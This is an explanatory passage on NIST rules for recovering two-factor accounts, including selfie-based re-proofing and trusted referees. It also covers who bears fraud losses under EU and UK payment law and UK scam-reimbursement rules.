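For an account with two-factor authentication, NIST accepts three ways to recover:

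- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as one on paper and one by post
- one recovery code plus a remaining login method, such as a password the customer still remembers
- a repeated identity check, if the customer proved an identity at sign-up

The first two are sensible because an attacker who has taken over a mailbox still needs something else. The third allows an impostor who gets through a remote check to recover the account without any of the customer's keys. If the company kept a good enough copy of the customer's document or biometric from sign-up, it need only repeat the step that links the person to that evidence, which could mean just a selfie. The same rule covers many accounts that use NIST's strongest form of login. A stricter rule applies only to customers who originally proved their identity in person at the highest level, whose biometric must be compared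 with the one staff collected at the time.

So the rules let a company reopen a customer's account based on a face, even if she protects it with a key that no generator can imitate. The notice that NIST requires after every recovery limits the damage. Companies must support at least two notification addresses, and if the only other address is the one that received the recovery code, they must also send a letter. NIST says that recovery may involve "extended waiting times", but it does not require companies to wait for the customer to respond.

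NIST recommends that companies offer trusted referees to people who cannot pass the automated checks. These are trained staff who can consider unusual evidence, for example from someone who is homeless or has lost documents in a flood. Referees will sometimes make mistakes, and impostors will try to exploit their sympathy. But without referees, stricter checks would permanently lock out some of the people with the fewest alternatives.

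### Who pays when a check fails?

Payment law in the EU and the UK puts most of the loss on the bank when a thief gets through its checks and moves money without the customer's consent. The bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, and can lose the whole amount if the bank proves that the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. A record showing that the login succeeded or the voice matched is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer approved the payment.

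The same laws require strong authentication for many payments, which means proof of two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. The European Banking Authority accepted voice recognition as one form of proof in a 2019 opinion, so European banks may still use a method that NIST forbids for logins. If a bank skips strong authentication, an honest customer generally bears none of the loss.

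Customers have less protection when a scammer tricks them into sending the money themselves. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to reimburse most victims of such scams for domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. Banks may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so a bank has a direct reason to improve its checks at sign-up. If a criminal uses a fake selfie to open an account there, the bank owes half of the reimbursement for scam payments into that account.

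The EU is moving partly in that direction. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. It would make banks refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, provided the victim reported the fraud to the police and the bank. As of December 2026, the regulation does not yet apply, so customers in most of the EU still depend on the older rules and whatever their bank chooses to offer.

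None of these payment rules covers a stolen Instagram account. European and UK data protection law requires companies to keep personal data reasonably secure, and victims can claim compensation if a company's violation harms them. But they have to prove the harm, while a bank customer can ask for a refund the next day. A social network that makes account recovery too easy therefore faces a much smaller and less certain bill than a bank does.
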